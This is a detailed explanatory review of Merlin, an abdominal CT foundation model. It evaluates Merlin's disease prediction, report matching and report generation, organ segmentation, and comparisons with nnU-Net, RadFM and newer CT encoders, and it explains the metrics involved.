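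For diabetes, the natural comparison is with a blood test. Peng, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal MRI‐Derived Liver, Visceral Fat, and Pancreatic Phenotypes Improve Prediction*, studied 36,833 British volunteers without type 2 diabetes. Their baseline combined the Cambridge Diabetes Risk Score with HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months. Adding MRI measurements of the liver, pancreas and deep belly fat improved the prediction, so abdominal images can contain information about diabetes that the usual tests miss. It is unknown whether Merlin extracts any of this information from CT scans, and its result for diabetes isn't encouraging.

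### Evidence from other hospitals

Some specialised tools have much broader evidence than Merlin's disease predictions. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes software that measures calcium in the coronary arteries. Its developers trained it on 1,636 heart CTs and tested it on 20,084 people from four large studies, who ranged from heavy smokers to patients with acute chest pain. Its scores closely matched those of experts, and people with higher scores had more heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. The software only measures calcium, but doctors can know how well it works on different kinds of patients.

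The best evidence on Merlin itself comes from Holland and colleagues. Their study isn't independent, because several of them also worked on Merlin, but it covers other hospitals and adjusts for other risk factors. They looked at diseases first recorded one to four years after the scan. Skipping the first year makes it less likely, though still possible, that the disease was already present but undiagnosed at the time of the scan.

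Instead of fine-tuning Merlin, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one scan. These features often match things people can recognise, such as an enlarged spleen or calcium in the aorta. The researchers tested each of the 343 features from Merlin's embeddings, along with features from reports and blood tests, against 141 future diagnoses. They had picked diagnoses that the models predicted well, so the results are probably better than for diseases in general.

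At Stanford, the researchers found 4,463 links between a feature and a later diagnosis, about half of them from Merlin's features. When they checked the links in 17,224 patients at a community hospital, 74% held up. This hospital is probably Site 2 of the Merlin paper, judging by its size and patient mix. Among 6,085 Mayo Clinic patients, 55% of the links from scans and reports held up. Simple classifiers on Merlin's embeddings also lost little accuracy when moved between hospitals. These results are good evidence that Merlin's embeddings contain signs of future disease that aren't specific to Stanford.

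However, most of the links became much weaker after Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other features that predicted the same disease. Only 27% of the links at Stanford remained. Ascites, for example, lost 54 of its 68 links, probably because it mostly indicates that a patient is very ill. Atherosclerosis in the aorta kept 11 of its 21 links to cardiovascular disease.

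Merlin scored 0.77 for kidney disease, but it may be predicting the disease mainly from the state of the blood vessels. The study found no feature in the scans or reports that tracked the decline of the kidneys themselves, and the scan feature with the broadest links to later kidney disease was calcium in the aorta. Waste products in the blood clearly tracked the decline, so a routine blood test could well be more accurate.

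One feature, which seems to reflect a pattern around the liver and bile ducts, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature. After adjustment, 52 of these links remained. The feature often appears in patients without a gallbladder, but gallbladder removal doesn't explain the higher risk. Holland and colleagues think Merlin may have learned a sign of disease that radiologists don't yet know, but the researchers can't say what it is.

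They also tested whether the new features improve on existing risk markers, a comparison the Merlin paper lacks. For 21 diseases, they collected 411 markers from published research, including blood tests and risk scores, and combined them with age, sex and race in prediction models. On patients from the Stanford test set and the community hospital, these models had an average AUROC of 0.749. Adding ten of the new features per disease raised it to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), but dementia prediction did not improve (0.871 to 0.870).

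The new features came from blood tests and reports as well as from Merlin, so Merlin's share of the 0.025 gain is unknown. The researchers already have the data to measure it by repeating the comparison with only the scan features.

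## How well does Merlin match scans to reports and write reports?

Merlin is good at matching Stanford scans to their reports. Given a scan and 64 findings sections, it ranks the right one first 70% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It is much weaker at writing reports. Its drafts look like radiology reports, but in an outside test they mentioned only about one in six of the abnormalities that radiologists had reported.

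### How the ranking works

The software embeds every scan and every report section in a pool, then calculates the cosine similarity of each scan with each section. An invented pool of three patients could look like this:

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Scan B | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Scan C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

To find the report for a scan, the software takes the highest number in that scan's row. This works for scans A and C, but scan B is slightly closer to report A than to its own report, so Recall@1 is 2/3. To find the scan for a report, the software takes the highest number in that report's column. This works for all three reports, so Recall@1 is 1. The two directions use the same similarities but can give different scores.

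Blankemeier and colleagues report these results for Stanford:

| Task | Recall@1, pool of 32 | Recall@1, pool of 64 | Recall@1, pool of 128 | Right match in the top 8 of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan to findings | 0.780 | 0.696 | 0.608 | 0.968 |
| Findings to scan | 0.776 | 0.687 | 0.594 | 0.965 |
| Scan to impression | 0.352 | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.663 |
| Impression to scan | 0.384 | 0.277 | 0.194 | 0.706 |
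| Guessing | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.125 |

In pools of 1,024, Merlin still ranks the right findings section first more than 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The comparison models in this test were weak. When matching findings in pools of 64, OpenCLIP scored 0.016, which is chance level, and BioMedCLIP scored 0.021. Neither was trained on these scans, and OpenCLIP's text limit is about a fifth of the length of an average findings section.

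The models that merge slices into one embedding are a fairer comparison because they were trained on Merlin's data. Even the best of them, the merged version of BioMedCLIP, did only slightly better than chance. Small training batches may be one reason. The merged ResnetCLIP, for example, compared each scan with only one wrong report at a time.

### Why impressions are the more telling test

A model can match many findings sections to their scans without recognising any current disease. Six independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the patients, are enough to single out one patient among 64 (2⁶ = 64). Real facts are less evenly split, so more are needed, but a findings section contains many. For example, it usually reveals the patient's sex and whether the gallbladder has been removed.

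An impression leaves out most of the detail in the findings. If a patient comes in with suspected appendicitis, the impression may not mention a gallbladder removed years ago. Merlin then has to match the scan to the main medical conclusion, in a kind of text it never saw in training. Its Recall@1 of 0.253 for impressions, about 16 times the chance level, is therefore better evidence of medical understanding than its 0.696 for findings.

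Part of the drop is unavoidable, because different patients can have nearly identical impressions. Suppose that eight of the 64 impressions in a pool amount to "no acute abnormality". Even a perfect reader could match only one of those eight on average, which would limit Recall@1 to 57/64, or 0.89.

### Matching at an outside hospital

Merlin's performance fell on 7,000 scans from an outside hospital. Blankemeier and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, but they write that Merlin did five to seven times as well as the other models there. At Stanford, it did about 33 times as well as BioMedCLIP on findings and 15 times as well on impressions. If the other models were again close to chance, Merlin's Recall@1 at the outside hospital was only about 0.08 to 0.15.

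Blankemeier and colleagues' explanation is that the two hospitals write reports differently. It is stronger here than for the 30 findings, because the text encoder has to process the unfamiliar reports themselves. The outside hospital's thicker slices probably contributed too.

The researchers suggest that radiologists could use this ability to find similar past cases. The test doesn't measure that directly, because it counts only the patient's own report as correct. A report ranked second might be just as useful because it describes another patient with the same disease, or it might describe someone who only shares the patient's sex and an old surgery. Radiologists would have to judge the retrieved cases to find out which is more common.

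### How Merlin drafts a report

To write reports, Merlin uses all 490 positions (7 x 7 x 10) in the image encoder's grid instead of condensing them into one embedding. Each position corresponds to a cube of the body about 4.8 cm wide, although its values also reflect the area around the cube. A 5 mm gallstone fills less than a thousandth of the cube's volume.

The adapter between the image encoder and the language model is linear. From the 2,048 numbers at each position, x, it calculates:

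h = Wx + b

The result, h, has 4,096 numbers, as many as the language model uses to represent a word. The language model therefore receives the scan as 490 additional "words", followed by the instruction for one section of the report.

The language model, RadLlama-7B, is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The team adapted it with a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix M unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

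M′ = M + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 100 and A is 100 by 4,096, together they have 0.8 million weights, or about 5% as many. The team trained roughly that share. They left Merlin's image encoder unchanged.

This kind of training adjusts the language model to give a high probability to each next word of the radiologist's report. This favours normal descriptions, because most organs in most reports are normal. If the image features raise the probability of gallstones from 10% to 40%, "normal" is still the more likely continuation, so a program that always picks the most likely words will leave out the stones. A classifier with a 30% threshold would flag the scan.

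### What the four metrics measure

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin's reports with those of RadFM, a general medical model that can also write text. These are the scores for the full findings section:

| Metric | What it compares | Merlin | RadFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words | 0.102 | 0.000 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 0.262 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore | Meaning of words in context | 0.588 | 0.224 |
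| RadGraph-F1 | Findings, body parts and the relations between them | 0.293 | 0.008 |

A wrong report can score higher than a correct one on BLEU and ROUGE-2. Suppose the radiologist writes "there is a small left pleural effusion" and the model writes "there is no left pleural effusion". The radiologist's sentence has six pairs of adjacent words and the model's has five. They share three, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/6 and the F1 version of ROUGE-2 is 0.55, even though the model has missed the effusion. "Small amount of fluid around the left lung" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no pairs with the radiologist's sentence.

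BERTScore compares word embeddings, so different wording lowers the score less. However, a sentence and its negation can have similar embeddings, so a report can score high even if its medical content is wrong.

RadGraph-F1 is the most useful of the four. Software extracts the findings and body parts from both reports, along with links such as "effusion, located in the left pleura", then measures how much the two sets overlap. A model that writes "right" instead of "left" gets credit for the effusion but not for its location. The metric doesn't give extra weight to dangerous errors, so a missed cancer may lower the score no more than a missed cyst.

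### Why normal organs score so well

Merlin's scores vary greatly between sections:

| Section | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | RadGraph-F1 | RadFM's RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal glands | 0.030 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.106 |
| Spleen | 0.002 | 0.710 | 0.805 | 0.283 |
| Pancreas | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.091 |
| Gallbladder | 0.006 | 0.632 | 0.721 | 0.152 |
| Kidneys and ureters | 0.269 | 0.385 | 0.387 | 0.091 |
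| Liver and biliary tree | 0.269 | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.080 |
| Lower thorax | 0.019 | 0.332 | 0.319 | 0.020 |
| Gastrointestinal tract | 0.013 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 0.092 |

The adrenal glands are usually normal, and Stanford's template has a stock phrase for this, "adrenal glands: normal". If 85% of the radiologists' adrenal sections consisted of this phrase, a program that wrote it for every patient without analysing the scan would score at least 0.85. Merlin's 0.879 may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect adrenal disease. Blankemeier and colleagues don't report this baseline, which would be the most useful one for this task.

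The stock phrases probably also explain why BLEU is close to 0 in the same sections. BLEU combines the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words by multiplying them:

BLEU = penalty for short texts x (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

A section with only two or three words has no four-word sequence to match, so the product is 0 or close to it even if the text is perfect.

The average RadGraph-F1 over Merlin's 13 sections is 0.50, but the full report scores 0.293. The average weights all sections equally, even one-word ones, while the full-report score gives more weight to long sections, where most abnormalities are. There may also be a copying error, since the musculoskeletal section has the same two RadGraph scores as the full report (0.293 for Merlin and 0.008 for RadFM).

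### Errors in the published examples

In one of the paper's annotated reports, Merlin correctly describes a thickened lining of the uterus but misses gallstones that the radiologist reported and that are visible on the scan.

Another patient had recently had a Whipple procedure, an operation that removes part of the pancreas. Merlin's report correctly describes the surgery and fluid in the pelvis, but mentions fluid around only the right lung when there was fluid around both. It also describes the uterus as surgically removed, while the radiologist's report describes a fibroid in it.

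The radiologist also made a mistake in this case, leaving the template's default "normal" for the pancreas and noting the surgery in the bowel section instead. Because the automatic metrics score Merlin's report against the radiologist's text, they would penalise Merlin's more accurate pancreas section.

The third example is much worse. Merlin's report has 274 words, compared with the radiologist's 154, and contradicts itself several times:

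| Merlin writes | Merlin also writes |
|---|---|
| The patient has had the gallbladder removed | The gallbladder appears normal |
| There is a 1 cm cyst in the left kidney | There are no focal kidney lesions |
| The liver is normal | There is a 1 cm lesion in the liver |

The second liver description is in the section on the pelvis, which then breaks off mid-sentence while describing the pancreas. Merlin also reports mild diverticulitis, an inflammation of the colon, where the radiologist found no bowel abnormality. It misses a widened ureter and a thickened bladder wall. This design can produce contradictions because the language model writes each section from the scan and a new instruction, without the earlier sections as input.

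Some details in Merlin's reports look invented. Merlin places the kidney cyst on "series 3 image 207", but its input is a single volume of 160 slices with no series numbers. It probably learned to imitate such references from radiologists' reports. This could mislead a reader, since a precise reference suggests that someone has checked the image.

Blankemeier and colleagues write that when Merlin reports a finding, that finding or a related one is usually present, and that Merlin tends to report too few abnormalities. A few examples can't establish how often either is true. The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and the paper has no large blinded study in which radiologists rate the reports. The team calls this part of the work an early demonstration.

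### How many abnormalities reach the report?

An outside test in *Decompose and Describe* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of the omissions. The released Merlin wrote reports for scans in its own dataset, and a classifier checked which of the 30 findings each report mentioned. The classifier was reliable, with an F1 of 0.953 on radiologists' reports.

Averaged over the findings, Merlin's reports had a recall of 0.167, a precision of 0.345 and an F1 of 0.168. They missed about five out of six abnormalities, and about two thirds of the abnormalities they mentioned weren't in the reference labels. The test may be somewhat harsh, because Wang and colleagues describe asking for a comprehensive report with one general instruction, while Merlin's report writer was trained to respond to instructions for single organ systems.

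Other models also leave out abnormalities that they can detect. When Wang and colleagues asked RadSight-8B about each finding separately, its recall on the Merlin dataset was 0.681, compared with 0.162 in its free-form reports. Precision was similar (0.313 and 0.353), so the higher recall didn't come just from answering yes more often at random.

Wang and colleagues reduced this gap by training models to list the abnormalities first and then write the report, one body region at a time. This raised the F1 of Merlin's reports to 0.307, compared with 0.255 after ordinary retraining on reports. The model's design stayed the same, so Merlin's image features must contain more information than its original reports convey. The team's own system had the highest F1 in the study, 0.394, but it still missed more than half of the abnormalities (recall 0.423).

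Listing abnormalities seems to make a model rely more on the scan. In a test on chest CTs, the language model in Wang and colleagues' own system directed 14.4% of its attention to the image while listing abnormalities, compared with 5.0% when trained to write reports directly. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model's output, but recall also rose.

### Was RadFM a strong rival?

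RadFM was a reasonable but weak baseline for Merlin. Few models could write reports from abdominal CTs when the team began, and RadFM's training data included such scans. It was trained on 15.5 million 2D images and 500,000 3D scans of many kinds, and its language model has 13 billion weights, almost twice as many as Merlin's.

However, Merlin's report generator had learned the headings and stock phrases of Stanford's reports, which raises its scores on all four metrics. RadFM had not trained on those reports. RadFM is also a general model, so beating it doesn't show that Merlin is better than a system designed only to write CT reports.

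RadFM does badly on chest CTs too. Wang and colleagues compared 12 systems on CT-RATE, and RadFM came second to last for the findings in its reports, with an F1 of 0.116, and last on the other five measures. Its image encoder is better than these reports suggest. According to Myronenko and colleagues, a classifier trained on the unchanged encoder reached an F1 of 0.43 on the same dataset. VoxelFM also did better with a simple classifier than with generated reports.

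Training RadFM on the same Stanford reports first would have made the comparison with Merlin fairer. The large gap in the paper mostly shows that a model does better on Stanford's reports when it has been adapted to them.

### Newer systems on Merlin's test scans

Myronenko and colleagues compile results for five models on the 5,125 scans in the public Merlin test set. One of the metrics they include is GREEN, which uses a language model to check reports for clinically significant errors. That model was trained mainly on chest X-ray reports, so GREEN may be less reliable for abdominal CTs.

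| Model | BLEU | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med3DVLM | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Merlin | 0.063 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Jolia | 0.119 | 0.317 | 0.324 |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.077 | 0.322 | 0.366 |

Merlin's RadGraph-F1 is lower here than in its own paper, probably in part because this version of the metric requires a stricter match. MedGemma 1.5, a general medical model from Google, has the highest BLEU score but almost no overlap in medical content, so BLEU can be misleading.

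NV-Reason-CT and Jolia both trained on the Merlin reports before this test. Myronenko and colleagues did this because their model normally writes longer reports with different sections, which would have lowered its scores even where the content was right.

Jolia's result raises doubts about what the scores measure. Its language model receives the whole scan as one "word" based on 576 numbers, while Merlin's receives 490 words based on about a million numbers, yet Jolia's RadGraph-F1 is 34% higher. Jolia's image encoder and language model may be better, but the result also suggests that a model can score well with only a rough summary of the scan if it uses the usual phrases well. *Jolia* (2026) notes that the model reports too few abnormalities and defaults to normal descriptions, as Merlin does. All the models in that study scored below zero on CRIMSON, another metric that uses a language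 model to judge clinical accuracy.

### Reports from scans without contrast

*A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Elbakry, Sheha and colleagues, 2026) tested Merlin on a harder task, using scans of 1,254 patients from an Egyptian population at two centres. The models received only scans taken without injected dye, but the radiologists who wrote the reference reports also had scans with dye. Nearly all of Merlin's training scans used dye, unlike the scans in this test.

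The researchers fine-tuned four report-writing models on 760 patients from the first centre, then tested them on 219 other patients there and 169 at the second centre, which supplied no training data. The table gives GREEN scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| M3D, not fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Merlin, not fine-tuned | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| M3D | 35.6 | 24.2 |
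| Merlin | 35.0 | 26.6 |
| BTB3D | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| CT2Rep | 65.0 | 40.5 |

Merlin was almost unusable without fine-tuning. M3D, a general 3D model, performed even worse at first but caught up with Merlin after training on the same 760 patients. This supports the view that the original comparison with RadFM depended heavily on which model had been trained on the local reports.

CT2Rep, a system designed to write chest CT reports, clearly performed best and also had the highest RadGraph score at both centres. Merlin's training on abdominal scans therefore gave it no advantage over a specialised report writer trained on another part of the body. But CT2Rep's lead shrank at the second centre, so some of that lead may come from learning the first centre's phrasing.

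Elbakry and colleagues warn that metrics based on shared wording give higher scores to such phrasing. But in one of their own examples, they credit a generated report with correctly describing the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, as free of clots. Doctors normally rely on dye to rule out a clot there, so the model may simply have written the usual sentence.

Merlin did better at classifying diseases. Its average AUROC over 53 conditions at the first centre was 0.691 on scans without dye, about the same as Pillar-0 (0.690) and above M3D (0.662). With several scans per patient, including those with dye, Merlin reached 0.765. Elbakry and colleagues conclude that scans without dye retain over 90% of the diagnostic power, but this treats an AUROC of 0 as the baseline. The figure is about 72% when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing.

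## How well does Merlin outline organs?

After further training, Merlin outlines abdominal organs about as well as nnU-Net, a widely used tool built for this job. With 29 training scans, Merlin's average Dice score was 4.7% higher than nnU-Net's. With all 293 training scans, nnU-Net's score was about 0.006 higher. This is the Merlin paper's clearest comparison with a purpose-built tool.

### From outlines to measurements

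Outlining organs, or segmentation, means assigning every voxel of a scan to a structure or to the background. Software can then measure each organ. On Merlin's grid, a voxel is 1.5 x 1.5 x 3 mm, or 6.75 cubic millimetres, so a spleen of 40,000 voxels has a volume of 270 ml. The average Hounsfield value inside an outline is also useful, because fat lowers it in the liver and bone loss lowers it in a vertebra. Blankemeier and colleagues suggest using such outlines to look for disease on scans taken for other reasons.

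The Dice score is only an indirect guide to how accurate these measurements are. Suppose a model draws every outline 1.5 mm inside the organ's true edge. For a ball-shaped organ with a radius of 7 cm, roughly the volume of a liver, the Dice score is 0.97 and the measured volume is 6% too low. For one with a radius of 2 cm, closer to a gallbladder, the Dice score is 0.88 and the volume is 21% too low. If the model instead includes too much on one side and too little on the other, the Dice score can be similar but the volume almost right.

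### Adding a decoder to Merlin

Each cell in Merlin's final image grid is a 4.8 cm cube, which is far too coarse for drawing the edge of a gallbladder. The team therefore added a U-Net decoder, which enlarges the grid in steps. Each step doubles the resolution and then refines the result with two layers. Five doublings bring the grid from 7 positions across the width of the scan back to 224.

Doubling alone can't restore detail that the encoder has discarded, so the team also added skip connections, which pass the outputs of earlier encoder layers directly to the matching steps of the decoder. The decoder can then combine information from the deep layers about which region contains the pancreas with information from the early layers about exactly where its edge is.

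### The contest with nnU-Net

nnU-Net is both a network and a framework for training it. The framework examines a dataset's voxel spacing and image sizes, then chooses the network's depth, the size of its filters and the size of the blocks it processes. It trains a new network from scratch for every dataset.

Blankemeier and colleagues ran all their models in this framework, preparing the scans the same way and training each model for 1,000 rounds. They compared the standard 3D nnU-Net with Swin UNETR, a transformer designed for medical segmentation, and with Merlin's network started from three sets of weights: Merlin's, those of a network trained on photographs, and random ones.

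The scans came from TotalSegmentator, a public dataset that shares its name with a tool for outlining 117 structures. The team kept 401 scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis: 293 for training, 74 for validation and 34 for testing. The official test set has 89 scans, according to *FlashSegmentator* (2026), but most didn't pass the team's filter.

| Comparison | With about 29 training scans | With 293 training scans |
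|---|---|---|
| Merlin and nnU-Net | Merlin 4.7% higher | nnU-Net about 0.006 higher |
| Merlin's weights and other starting weights in the same network | Merlin's weights best | Merlin's weights best, with differences of around 0.01 |

Swin UNETR did clearly worse, with a Dice score 6.3% below those of the other networks.

Merlin's deficit of 0.006 with the full data contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that it outperformed "carefully chosen single-task baseline models across all tasks". Merlin matched or beat the specialists on every task only if a deficit that small counts as a match. The discussion also lists segmentation among the tasks for which Merlin needs more work.

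The comparison model was an nnU-Net trained on the same scans as Merlin, not the finished TotalSegmentator tool. A comparison with TotalSegmentator would also be useful, because a hospital could use it to outline organs today without training a model.

### Where the gain with few scans comes from

With about 29 training scans, Merlin beat nnU-Net on 12 of the 20 structures. If each structure were a coin toss between two equally good models, Merlin would win at least 12 about a quarter of the time. The evidence for Merlin therefore comes from the size of its wins rather than their number.

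Merlin's largest gain by far was on the prostate, where its Dice score was 41% higher. If this figure and the 4.7% average gain are both differences in Dice points, the prostate accounts for 0.41/20 = 0.02 of the 0.047 average, or a little under half. The other 19 structures would still have an average gain of 0.028. If the percentages are relative, the prostate's share is probably smaller, because Dice scores for the prostate tend to be low to begin with.

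Only men have a prostate, and chest scans don't show it, so the 29 training scans may have included only a few examples. Earlier training should help most when examples are scarce. The test set must also have fewer prostates than livers, so a few patients could have a large effect on the 41%.

Merlin's advantage is plausible, since other models also benefit from earlier training when labels are scarce. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans and adapted to six segmentation datasets. With 10 labelled scans per dataset, the adapted model's Dice score was on average 0.03 higher than that of the same network trained from scratch. Each test was repeated with three random selections of training scans. The Merlin paper describes only one random selection of 10%, so a different 29 scans might have given a larger or smaller gain.

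The paper also shows outlines for one patient from the models trained on a tenth of the data. nnU-Net missed part of the descending colon and drew the bladder too large in one slice. Merlin missed part of the small bowel, and both models got the bladder wrong in another slice. Errors in the bladder outline matter if a doctor wants to know its volume, even when the average Dice score is high.

### What a test on 34 scans can resolve

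The 0.006 gap between Merlin and nnU-Net is too small for this test to confirm that either is better. *VoxForge* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2026), a later study that used the same 34 test scans and 20 structures, reported a Dice score of 0.888 for Merlin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.852 to 0.919. The interval extends more than 0.03 in either direction, about five times the gap.

Comparing two models scan by scan is more precise, because a difficult scan usually lowers both scores. In one such comparison on 34 scans, Anirudh and Thiagarajan found a difference of 0.009, with an interval from -0.004 to 0.022, which is still ±0.013. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of scans, so narrowing it to ±0.006 would take about 34 × (0.013/0.006)² = 160 scans, if the models' scores varied as much from scan to scan.

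The reference outlines may also favour nnU-Net slightly, and the 0.006 difference is small enough for that to matter. According to *FlashSegmentator*, TotalSegmentator's developers made the outlines with the help of a model, and people then reviewed them. The developers built TotalSegmentator on nnU-Net, so the outlines may resemble nnU-Net's own, for example in where the colon ends. A test on outlines drawn entirely by hand would avoid this problem. One such dataset, BTCV, has 30 abdominal CTs with 13 outlined structures.

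### Why more data helped nnU-Net catch up

Blankemeier and colleagues suggest two reasons why nnU-Net did better than Merlin when both used all the training scans. One is that Merlin's 152-layer network, which was designed for classifying images, may be deep enough to overfit, learning details of the training scans that don't apply to new ones. But overfitting usually gets worse with less data, and Merlin was ahead with 29 scans. Merlin's earlier training may have outweighed the problem when there were so few scans.

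Their other explanation is that nnU-Net's settings suit its own network. The framework matches the size of the image blocks to the area that the network can take into account, while Merlin's network has a fixed design. Harsy and colleagues provide good evidence that this matters. They tested their own model on a dataset of pancreas scans whose voxels are much longer in one direction than in the others:

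| Network design | Starting weights | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 0.565 |
| Fixed | From earlier training | 0.618 |
| Adapted to the dataset by nnU-Net | Random | 0.637 |
| Adapted to the dataset by nnU-Net | From earlier training | 0.670 |

Pretraining helped both designs, but the pretrained fixed network still did worse than an adapted one trained from scratch. Merlin is also a pretrained network with a fixed design. This dataset is an extreme case, though. Over 34 datasets, adaptation added an average of only 0.012, which is still twice nnU-Net's lead over Merlin.

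With 293 labelled scans, the choice of starting weights changed the score of Merlin's network by only around 0.01. Merlin's week of training on 15,331 scans therefore added little to segmentation once enough outlines were available. The training may also have been a poor fit for segmentation, because matching a scan to its report doesn't require finding the exact edge of the liver.

nnU-Net also outperformed Merlin in a broader test by Harsy and colleagues. They fine-tuned Merlin and six other existing foundation models inside the nnU-Net framework on 34 datasets of organs, tumours and other targets. None beat nnU-Net on average, and the best, CT-FM, was 0.011 behind. Among eight foundation models, including the team's own, Merlin had the fifth-best average rank overall and the sixth-best on CT alone.

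The team includes developers of nnU-Net, and the setup didn't use the voxel size that Merlin was trained on, which may have put Merlin at a disadvantage. But developers favouring their older tool wouldn't fully explain the result, because the team's new foundation model beat nnU-Net by 0.019. HoloCT, a general model described in *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026), also beat nnU-Net on some structures.

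Merlin's earlier training didn't make its outlines more robust to new data either. Harsy and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on another in seven settings, mostly with MRI scans. Merlin's average Dice fell from 0.814 on data from the same dataset to 0.705 on new data, where a network trained from scratch scored 0.704. Merlin's earlier training didn't include MRI, so a test with only abdominal CTs might give a better result.

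### Merlin against newer CT encoders

Anirudh and Thiagarajan, both at Amazon, compared Merlin's encoder with newer ones in November 2026. Unlike the Merlin team, they left every encoder unchanged and trained only a decoder, much as in a linear probe. They used the same numbers of TotalSegmentator scans as the Merlin team, plus a setting with only three training scans. VoxForge is their own model, and nnFoundation comes in two versions with different network designs. These are the average Dice scores:

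| Encoder | 3 training scans | 29 training scans | 293 training scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxForge | 0.768 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| nnFoundation (transformer) | 0.709 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| nnFoundation (convolutional) | 0.720 | 0.822 | 0.894 |
| Merlin | 0.704 | 0.838 | 0.888 |
| SPECTRE | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.876 |
| VoxelFM | 0.660 | 0.799 | 0.869 |
| CT-Instruct | 0.530 | 0.718 | 0.825 |

Merlin ranked fourth of seven models with all the training scans and third with 29. This is a good result for an older model trained on far fewer scans than most of the others. SPECTRE, VoxelFM and CT-Instruct all scored lower, even though their earlier training had included TotalSegmentator images and, for CT-Instruct, the outlines as well.

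However, VoxForge was clearly better than Merlin. With 29 labelled scans, it scored almost as high as Merlin did with 293. VoxForge had already been trained on 235,000 MRI and CT scans, and it divides each scan into small cubes of 8 x 8 x 8 voxels, which helps preserve fine detail.

Merlin was also given a coarser image. The researchers gave each encoder voxels of a size used in its training, and Merlin was trained only on slices spaced 3 mm apart. VoxForge's CT training used spacings of about 0.8 to 2.3 mm. This is a fair way to test the released models, but part of the gap may come from the resolution rather than from what Merlin learned.

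The prostate was difficult for VoxForge too. Its Dice score for the prostate was 0.43 with three training scans, 0.62 with 29 and 0.70 with 293, the lowest of the 20 structures each time. Its score for the sacrum was at least 0.97 in all three settings. An average over 20 structures can therefore be high even when some organs are poorly outlined.

Merlin did better in some of the study's other CT tests. It scored highest on the pancreas and its tumours (0.612, compared with 0.599 for VoxForge) and on strokes in head CTs (0.451, compared with 0.432), although the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The stroke result is surprising because Merlin had never trained on head scans. Merlin was weaker on liver tumours that are visible without injected dye, scoring 0.342 to VoxForge's 0.472. Across all eight CT tests, its average rank was 2.9, almost the same as SPECTRE's 2.8 and behind VoxForge's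 1.6.

The study didn't include an nnU-Net trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether any of these encoders beats a purpose-built tool. Anirudh and Thiagarajan cite earlier work in which nnU-Net still outperformed unchanged encoders with trained decoders.

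## Which of Merlin's rivals were specialised tools, and did it beat them?

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin with specialised tools only on organ outlining, where it beat Swin UNETR and roughly tied with nnU-Net. For the other five types of task, they compared it with general models or with networks they had trained themselves. Merlin had the higher average score each time, although some of its leads were small.

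### The rivals by kind

| Kind of rival | Models | What their developers designed them for |
|---|---|---|
| 2D image-text models as released | OpenCLIP, BioMedCLIP | Matching single images with captions |
| 2D image-text models retrained on Merlin's data | OpenCLIP, BioMedCLIP, ResnetCLIP | The same, then adapted to CT by the Merlin team |
| 3D image-only networks | Swin UNETR, 3D ResNet-152 | Segmentation (Swin UNETR) and classifying images (ResNet) |
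| General embedding models | MedImageInsight, Google CT Foundation | Supplying embeddings for many kinds of medical images, or for CTs of any body part |
| "Chest CT" models | CT-CLIP, M3FM, CT-FM | Various tasks on CT scans |
| General medical model that writes text | RadFM | Many tasks on 2D and 3D images |
| Segmentation systems | nnU-Net, Swin UNETR | Outlining structures in medical scans |
| Control networks | Merlin's own network and similar ones, with less or different training | Measuring the effect of one design choice |

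Swin UNETR appears twice because the team also used it to classify scans, which is not what it was designed for.

M3FM is close to a specialised tool, since its developers built it for lung cancer screening. But the Merlin team tested M3FM on 24 conditions, including fractures and liver cysts.

CT-FM, the strongest of the three rivals in this test, tied with Merlin and is probably not a chest model. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025), which introduced CT-FM, describes training it on 148,000 CTs from a public collection covering different types of cancer. Its developers tested it on whole-body segmentation and head scans, among other things. Blankemeier and colleagues, however, write that all the rivals trained on chest scans. NIH writes that Merlin did as well as or better than "models trained exclusively on chest scans", a description that doesn't seem to fit CT-FM.

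### Results for each type of task

The table shows Merlin's strongest rival for each type of task, leaving out versions of Merlin that differ only in how the team combined reports and diagnosis codes. The last two rows are tests outside the 752 tasks.

| Type of task | Strongest rival | Designed for this task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting findings from prompts | OpenCLIP, retrained, with merged slices | No | Merlin ahead, F1 0.741 to 0.632 |
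| Predicting phenotypes | Merlin's image network, trained on codes only | No, but trained only for this | Merlin ahead, AUROC 0.812 to 0.801 |
| Matching scans to reports | BioMedCLIP, retrained, with merged slices | Only for 2D images | Merlin far ahead, Recall@1 0.696 to slightly above 0.016 |
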